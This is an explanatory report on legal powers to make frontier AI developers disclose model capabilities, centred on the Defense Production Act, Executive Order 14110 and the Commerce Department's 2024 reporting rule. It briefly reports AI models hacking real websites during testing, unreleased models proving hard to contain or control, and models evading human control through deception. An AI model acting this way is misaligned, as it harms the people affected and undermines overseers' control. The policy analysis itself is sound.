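# Legal powers to make private AI developers disclose what their models can do

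## What it means to compel disclosure

Compelled disclosure is the use of law to make a person or company reveal information they would otherwise keep private. Governments routinely require it of banks, drug makers and chemical plants. Since 2023, several have also begun to require it of companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, to learn what those models can do and what harm could result.

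Three legal tools have mattered most. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial readiness, to require reports from AI developers. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

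### Frontier models and how the laws find them

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve as the base for many different applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system more exactly, as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition is sensible but awkward to legislate, because somebody would first have to rank every model, including those that nobody outside the companies that built them has seen.

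So most of the laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of chips running continuously at 10^20 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days.

A model's error at predicting text falls in a regular way as training compute rises, so regulators can use the amount of compute to roughly forecast the model's ability. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), outsiders can also quantify and detect compute, partly because so few firms make the chips. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a government can step in before there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases much of its case for compute thresholds on this advantage.

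Compute is only a proxy for capability. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further on selected data), reuse components of other models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference (running the finished model). Existing thresholds don't count inference. They also become outdated as frontier systems use more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the amount has doubled about every six months. Developers supply the compute figures themselves, and the same study found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical means of checking them. A threshold can help a regulator decide which companies to look at, but finding out what their models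 can do requires testing.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations cover ordinary tasks, such as fixing faults in real software, but governments are interested in the ones that cover dangerous tasks. Before the developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it assessed the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automating AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the results.

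These tests are becoming less useful as models reach the top scores. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The evaluation group METR examined the grounds for this conclusion in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Because the models had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had conceded that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured gains in capability. Increasingly, the most telling evidence about a frontier model is the experience of the engineers who use it every day, and that evidence exists only inside the company.

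### Why outsiders know so little

Even with perfect tests, the developer would know more than anyone else, because it holds the model, the training records and the usage logs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but they have none of these for a model used only internally. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where US regulators keep inspectors on site, and with drug makers, who must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

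Some facts about AI developers are very hard to learn from outside. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic handled 133 million contractor chats without the filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The public learned of this from the company's own risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

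A developer may not know what its own models can do. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during testing, and that the company noticed only when events at its rival OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. A duty to report what the company already knew would not have revealed these incidents before that review, so a law meant to uncover such facts must also require companies to look for them.

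### Promises, tests, licenses and leaks

Governments also learn about models in ways that are easily confused with compulsion. The loosest is the voluntary commitment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The White House announced its own industry accord in September 2026, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Such promises can have legal side effects. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to think carefully before making any and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. But the company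 decides what to promise and what to publish. thezvi welcomed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for revealing a good deal that the company did not have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and it already had them with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Few statutes would give a government that much access to a model, but the agreements are voluntary. The 30-day review window that President Trump created by executive order in June 2026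 is also voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

Licensing goes further than a pure disclosure law, which leaves the company to decide whether to proceed. A licensing authority can forbid the activity until it is satisfied, with disclosure as a condition of permission. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government vetting before release, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In practice, the two approaches can be hard to distinguish. The administration finished a testing framework under the June order in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026),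 in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system whose coverage outsiders cannot establish.

Leaks need no cooperation from the company. Whistleblower laws can make leaking safer, but Kwon and Casper point out how much still depends on the insider, who has to recognize the problem, understand why a regulator would care and accept the risk to their career. The public also gets only the fragments that the insider happened to see.

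### Five questions for any disclosure law

A disclosure law is easiest to understand, and to compare with others, through its answers to five questions:

1. Whom does it bind? Most laws pick out developers by training compute, by revenue or by both.
2. What does it ask for? The answer may be a policy document, a set of test results, a risk assessment or the model itself.
3. What triggers it? Candidates include planning a training run, releasing a model, suffering an incident and the end of a quarter.
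4. Who receives the answer?
5. What sanction backs it, both for a company that stays silent and for one that misleads? The misleading report is the harder problem, because a missing document is obvious and a false one may not be.

Two kinds of power can compel disclosure, and they differ in what triggers it. A standing duty obliges a company to report or publish at set times or events, without being asked. An information request is a formal demand from an authority for specified documents or answers. Requests can go into much more detail, but the official has to know what to ask and whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator cannot demand the facts that would show that an internal model falls under its authority, such as the model's training compute and uses, until it has that authority. Standing duties avoid this problem but usually produce less detailed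 answers.

A letter from a member of Congress is not an information request in this sense, because individual members cannot compel an answer. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led a group of lawmakers in asking Anthropic about its security incidents. The company replied two weeks later, and a follow-up letter from Casar's office listed questions the company had "failed to fully answer", including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

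The effect of disclosure depends on who receives the information as well as what it contains. Publication lets independent researchers, customers and journalists check a company's statements against one another, but it also informs competitors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal use could push rivals to speed up their own automated research. They recommend that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties. Confidential reporting allows franker answers, but leaves the office that receives them solely responsible for understanding them.

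A company's account of a model is different from access to the model, and nearly everything a law can require in writing is an account. Brundage and colleagues grade outside checks by four assurance levels. At level one the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at level four the auditor could rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Access can reveal things that accounts leave out. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

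### Capabilities, risks, incidents and research speed

A law can ask about four different things, and an honest, complete answer about one of them may contain nothing about the rest.

Capabilities are the things a model can do when someone tries to get it to do them. Risk is a judgment about how likely harm is once safeguards are in place, so a company can truthfully report a low risk from a very powerful model. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings (a model acting against its developer's intentions where the damage could be grave) as "low", up from "very low" in February. A regulator who received only the rating would learn little beyond the fact that it had risen. Incidents are events that have already happened, and Kwon and Casper observe that incident reports capture failures but miss the normal operations that led up to them.

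The fourth subject, and the easiest to miss, is how much AI speeds up the company's own research. It matters because a developer that uses its best model to build the next one can pull ahead without outsiders noticing. The speed-up is also hard to measure. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold average gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimated that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both estimates can be true, since faster coding leaves other bottlenecks in place. In the February assessment that METR reviewed, the question was instead whether the model could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The answer could be no even if the speed-up were large, because a tool can make a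 team much faster without replacing anyone on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest firmer indicators, such as the share of the company's inference that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

### A model that never leaves the company

One hypothetical case is difficult for every law of this kind. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It never releases the model to anyone, but for nine months uses it to double the pace of its own research.

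The company's figures exceed the size thresholds in both California and the European Union, but it makes no release that would trigger a disclosure duty. If all goes smoothly, it also has no incident to report.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that both companies hold models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models have proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and does not measure the gap between internal and public models, so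 readers cannot check its size. The existence of a gap is harder to doubt, since Mills points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

The best-documented example is more modest. In its August risk report, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release. By thezvi's reading of the report, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model then available. Anthropic called this a noticeable improvement, though smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in the report, which came out on August 14 and covered events up to July 15.

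## The power to survey an industry: reporting under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry toward military needs. That requires knowing what industry can produce, and section 705 of the Act lets the president find out. Executive Order 14110 relied on that section.

### What section 705 allows

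The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, authorizes the president to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. The president may require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of how well American industry could support the national defense.

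A competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry under the Act before it begins, and the government must make sure no responsible agency already has adequate data. Neither condition is much of an obstacle with frontier AI, because the developers hold nearly all the relevant facts.

Anyone who willfully refuses to comply commits a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. In 1992 Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000, and it has not changed it since. A fine of that size would not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but the prison term might well deter its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Section 705 has no separate offense for a false answer, so a company that lied would have more to fear from the general federal law against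 false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison.

Under the same section, officials may not publish or disclose information that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer.

### Surveys before 2023

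Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, runs the surveys. Usually at the request of the military or agencies such as NASA, BIS asks the companies in one sector about their staff, suppliers, finances and research. In June 2012, for example, it worked with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office to begin surveying the companies that supply the space industry. According to the bureau's *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive'*, the aim was to understand a complicated supply network that the government could see little of. The survey program continued after Biden's AI order ended, and the bureau's 2025 paperwork for it, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, still cites section 705.

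These surveys are compulsory, but they are not designed to monitor individual companies. In a survey of pharmaceutical ingredients, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that it understood their forecasts to be speculative and wanted them only for aggregate statistics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that the bureau usually studies an industry for a limited time, writes a long assessment and then stops.

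One of those assessments, the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, was released by the Commerce Department in August 1994 (Charles, 1995, *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*). Based on questionnaires sent to companies and universities, it estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1993. Of the 34 companies that rated America's standing, 17 thought its lead was eroding and that it had already fallen behind in some areas, as did 13 of the 22 universities. The summary covers sales, research budgets and Japanese competition, and criticizes the government's AI statistics as too poor to inform policy.

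Bullock correctly describes this assessment as an earlier survey of the same industry. It is weaker as a precedent for section 705, because the department's stated legal basis was two defense authorization acts that had ordered reports on critical technologies.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

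The order defines a dual-use foundation model by five features. The model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are evading human control through deception, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

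A model with the underlying ability meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request, so a company could not avoid reporting by citing those safeguards.

Because the duty began before there was a model to test, the order relied on technical thresholds, which the Secretary was to define and keep up to date. Until the Secretary defined them, reporting was to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It was also to cover computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which companies train models, if they were in a single data center and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

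Developers had to report on four subjects:

- **Training.** Companies had to describe current and planned work on such models.
- **Security.** They had to explain how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, both physically and against hacking.
- **Model weights.** The weights are the learned parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies had to report who owned and possessed them and what protected them.
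- **Red-team results.** Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Companies had to hand over the results and describe what they had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, the order required results on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop or obtain, could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, could use tools to influence real or virtual events, or could replicate itself. Developers' own evaluations still cover much the same dangerous abilities.

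This part of the order covered only the results of testing "that the company has conducted", and section 4.2 did not require any testing. This was a large gap, because a developer that tested less would have had less to report, and one that ran no tests could truthfully have answered that it had no results.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied to cloud companies and other organizations as well as AI developers.

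### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent its first questions in a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), later called the survey a pilot.

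Outsiders learned little about the survey. The White House announced that month that the Commerce Department had begun compelling reports, including the results of safety tests. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) inferred only in September that the announcement probably referred to the survey, based on the text of the proposed rule. The September notice gives the survey's date and purpose, but not the names of the companies or any of their answers.

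### The rule proposed in September 2024

The order had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau never finalized the rule, because President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

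The rule would have worked in stages. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed the bureau if it was conducting a large enough training run, acquiring or building a large computing cluster, or planning any of these within the next six months.

The notice could be short. After receiving it, the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them all. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, as many times as necessary. It would have seven days to clarify an answer if the bureau asked, though it could request more time. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

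This sequence combines a standing duty to notify with an information request. It avoids the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs facts about a model before it has the authority to demand them. The bureau learns whom to question from the company's notice, and can then make its questions as detailed as it likes.

The notice requirement depended on compute alone. The rule repeated the order's five-part definition, but a company planning a training run above 10^26 operations had to notify the bureau regardless of what it expected the model to be able to do. "Training" included later stages such as fine-tuning. The rule did not specify whether a company had to add up several smaller runs on the same model, which would have mattered to developers that built models in steps.

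The thresholds were not quite the order's:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
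| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

Raising the minimum network speed in the cluster definition exempts clusters with slower links, but dropping the single-site condition brings in machines spread over several buildings if the links between them are fast enough. The notice's introduction is confusing because it describes the order's conditions as included and then invites comments on the new ones, but the text of the regulation has the new figures.

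At the time, the bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or nearly all existing models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small amount for firms that can afford such training runs.

The list of topics was open-ended. The bureau's questions had to address the order's subjects but "may not be limited to" them. The rule also listed another topic, which covered other information about safety and reliability and any activities or risks of concern to national security. The notice attributes this topic to section 4.2 of the order, but the order's published text does not include it. Under this topic, officials could have asked about nearly anything, including how much a company's models were speeding up its own research,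 which the order did not mention.

The bureau argued that military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI, so the government had to know which companies were building the strongest models, whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use, and what an enemy might do with them. Critics doubted that the Act gave the bureau the power to require this information.

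### What the companies wanted changed

According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions, and steps to keep the answers secure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended a single report each year.

How often companies file affects how much warning the bureau would get. If each notice covers the next six months, quarterly filing puts every date within two successive notices, so the bureau would see each plan twice. Filing twice a year would let it see each plan once, and filing once a year would give it no advance warning of runs in half of the year. Anthropic's proposal would have been workable, but a company that changed its plans just after filing could have finished a large run, perhaps in under two weeks, before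 its next notice was due.

Even quarterly reports could miss a sudden development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, raised this problem in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). It suggested extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened, and a schedule that accounted for the length of large training runs.

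OpenAI's requests would have narrowed the bureau's powers more than Anthropic's. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The second phrase comes from the order itself, so OpenAI was in effect asking the bureau to keep to its stated purpose. A company has good reason to want this, since its answers to an industrial survey could otherwise be used later in an unrelated decision. Standardized questions also make companies easier to compare. But they work best when officials already know what to ask, and with frontier models they often don't. The most valuable part of the rule was probably the freedom to ask about dangers that nobody had thought of when the bureau wrote it.

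### What officials would have learned

Companies already publish system cards, which describe a model and its test results, usually at release. Governments can't use them to learn what is coming. The rule would have given officials a schedule of the largest training runs planned in the United States for the next six months, and a list of the biggest computing clusters with their locations and power. It would have applied whether or not the company meant to release the model.

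Officials would also have learned who held each model's weights and how well the company guarded them. Companies have good reason not to publish these details, because publishing them would help thieves. Officials would have received red-team results with the right to ask follow-up questions, which readers of a system card don't have. When Representative Casar's office thought that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about security incidents, it could only write to the company again. The bureau could have demanded an answer within seven days, backed by criminal penalties.

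### Secrecy, checking and foreign developers

None of this would have reached the public, because under the notice everything companies submitted would have been confidential under section 705. Officials would have had to interpret the answers without outside help. Bullock, who supported the rule, thought that collecting the reports would build the expertise to do so.

The rule also had no independent check on accuracy. The bureau could send back incomplete answers but had no procedure for verifying complete ones. Section 705 permits inspections and sworn testimony, but the bureau proposed to rely on written answers. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recommended a confidential channel for workers at the companies and a registry of large concentrations of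 chips. A registry would have let officials compare a company's account of its clusters with other records. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also proposed a reporting route for staff and third parties, along with a role for outside evaluators. Neither group's proposals would have required the bureau to test models itself, but they would have made a company's omissions easier to detect.

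The rule mostly did not cover foreign developers. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company that trained its models abroad would have had nothing to file, however capable the models were.

The order tried to cover part of that gap by using emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The reports would have identified the customer and the training run, but would not have had to include test results. They also would not have covered foreign developers that trained models in their own data centers abroad.

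## Does the Defense Production Act permit such reporting?

In 2023 no act of Congress required AI developers to report to the federal government, so Biden's order needed a power that Congress had already granted. The argument that section 705 supplied one has four steps:

1. The president may collect any information that is necessary or appropriate to administer the Defense Production Act.
2. The Act serves the national defense, which it defines very broadly.
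3. Frontier models bear on the national defense, so defined.
4. Nothing in the Act limits the government to asking once.

Bullock defended the argument in 2024, drawing on James Baker, a former federal judge who in 2021 had studied how the Act could be used to govern AI. Baker thought that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", but predicted that using it on private AI companies would meet "challenge and controversy". Prominent Republicans did call the reporting requirement unlawful within weeks of Biden's order.

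### Information for what purpose?

Information demanded under section 705 has to serve the administration or enforcement of the Act, so the section's reach depends on what the Act lets a president do. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president fund new productive capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions and general powers, including section 705.

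In its Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to connect its questions to decisions of this kind. For example, it said that knowing how many companies were building frontier models would help officials decide whether to stimulate more development.

The results that safety researchers most wanted have the weakest connection to defense production. Whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, has little to do with the supply of military equipment. The bureau argued that officials needed to know whether to invest in the defense industrial base to counteract such dangers. A skeptical judge could have concluded that the bureau was presenting a safety rule as a supply survey. The bureau had a better argument, that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, but it would still have had to name something it might do under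 the Act with the results.

### An emergency statute?

The Act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign nations' militaries and infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003.

In its comment on the proposed rule, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that the Act is an emergency law and that officials should not use it outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defense production.

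The Act's history is evidence against this reading. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the 1950 Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property, cap wages and prices, and settle labor disputes. It kept the other three and has since renewed them in peacetime dozens of times. Congress would have had little reason to separate the titles if it had thought of the whole Act as a wartime measure. A current bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, is further evidence. It would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which would be unnecessary if the law already did so. The bill would not add this limit to section 705.

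Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes far from weapons production. Bullock cites the government directing natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. The second example is weaker because a separate part of the Act, with its own procedures, governs foreign acquisitions. But presidents have used the Act for many other purposes, including medical supplies during the pandemic and clean energy under Biden. More recently, Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that the president had formally declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense.

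Colin Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a law for wartime mobilization has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. That is a fair criticism of the policy, and decades of presidential practice do not by themselves make such uses lawful. But Congress has seen how presidents use the Act and has mostly responded by renewing it and widening its definitions.

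After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush raised a narrower worry, that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. The remark is awkward for defenders of the AI survey because it came from the president who had just signed the law. But Bush was objecting to the use of the power, and in 2003 Congress added studies of the industrial base to section 705 without limiting them to wartime.

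### Asking every quarter

The bureau's earlier studies ended with a report, whereas the proposed AI rule had no end date. Bullock replies that nothing in the Act forbids a continuing survey. The wording of section 705 also gives some support for one. It lets the president act "by regulation" and require both reports and "the keeping of such records". Regulations normally stay in force until repealed, and a duty to keep records makes little sense if the government can ask for information only once.

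The sentence about industry studies is less helpful to the bureau, because the word "study" suggests something with a beginning and an end, while the notice called the quarterly reports an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. But the bureau did not rely on that sentence alone. Congress added it as one thing that the general power "includes", so the general power is wider.

### Major questions and the end of Chevron

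Two developments at the Supreme Court have made it harder for the executive branch to find new uses for old laws.

One possible challenge would have relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts won't read a power of vast economic and political significance into a statute unless Congress granted it clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. A challenger could have pointed out that the reporting requirement also put an old statute to a new use, on a subject of enormous political interest.

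The parallels are limited because the proposed rule would have made a handful of rich companies answer questions without restricting what they built or sold. More importantly, section 705 explicitly grants the disputed power. In February 2026 the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. That law lets the president regulate imports but does not mention tariffs, whereas section 705 mentions reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony. A president who tried to make the reports a condition for releasing a model would be much more vulnerable to the doctrine.

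The other development was the end of Chevron deference, a 1984 doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before the bureau proposed its rule. A judge would now decide what "national defense" covers without deferring to the bureau's reading.

The loss of *Chevron* deference matters less here than for most regulations. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that Congress can leave choices to officials, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", which is about as much freedom as Congress ever gives a president.

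A court would very probably have upheld a single survey like the one the bureau sent in January 2024, and there was a good chance it would have upheld the quarterly system too. The clause that let officials go beyond the listed topics was the most likely to be struck down, but a judge could have rejected only a particular question that had no connection to the Act and left the rest in place.

### Why no court decided

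To sue in federal court, a party has to show that the government's action injures it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation had no training runs to report, so it would have struggled to show injury. The clearly injured parties were the developers and the owners of large computing clusters, such as cloud companies.

Courts generally review rules only once they are final, and the quarterly reporting system never became a final rule. The January 2024 survey was binding, however, so a company that received it could have sued. It could also have refused to answer, at the risk of criminal penalties, and disputed the demand when the government tried to enforce it.

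No recipient is known to have tried either. Bullock points out that the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. A company that sued would also have been fighting in public to keep its safety tests from the government. The companies that could have sued therefore didn't want to, and critics who thought the reporting unlawful had no case of their own to bring.

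### Revocation, and what survived it

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new AI policy. The bureau's rule was still only a proposal, so it did not bind companies whether the bureau formally withdrew it or simply abandoned it.

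Even though Biden's order was revoked, the Commerce Department could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new order from the president. Biden's order had instructed the department to use section 705 on AI developers, but the department's authority to use the section came from Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012. The Congressional Research Service still described the 2012 order as operative in August 2026.

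The bureau still conducts surveys. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it and the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back additive manufacturing (3D printing), according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary, and they are in force until December 11, 2026. Congress has to keep renewing them, and for about a year it has done so a few months at a time.

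| Period | Status of the Act's temporary powers |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force under a renewal passed in 2018 |
| October to November 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a stopgap law |
| To September 30, 2026 | In force under the annual defense authorization act |
| To December 11, 2026 | In force under another stopgap law |

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act is one sentence in a long funding bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes only the expiry date, so the president has the same powers as before. The president signed the bill on September 2, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

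Section 705, which grants the power to demand information, lapses if the Act is not renewed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions, including the review of foreign investments and the rules on voluntary agreements between companies, and Section 705 is not among them.

During a lapse, the government could not send new demands. It is less clear whether companies would still have to answer a survey already under way. The law firm Haynes Boone points to a clause that preserves contracts and other obligations "entered into" before the Act expires. That clause protects a factory's contract with the Army, but a company that has only received a questionnaire has not entered into anything in the usual sense, and could reasonably argue that its duty to answer ended with the Act.

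Congress has extended the Act many times and will probably do so again. A funding bill could include the extension, but in late November lawmakers still had to choose between full-year funding and another stopgap, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported. H.R. 7688 would renew the Act until 2031, raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000, and bar the president from using such demands to obtain sensitive personal information. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Representative French Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed attaching the five-year extension to the annual defense bill instead.

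### The Pentagon and Anthropic

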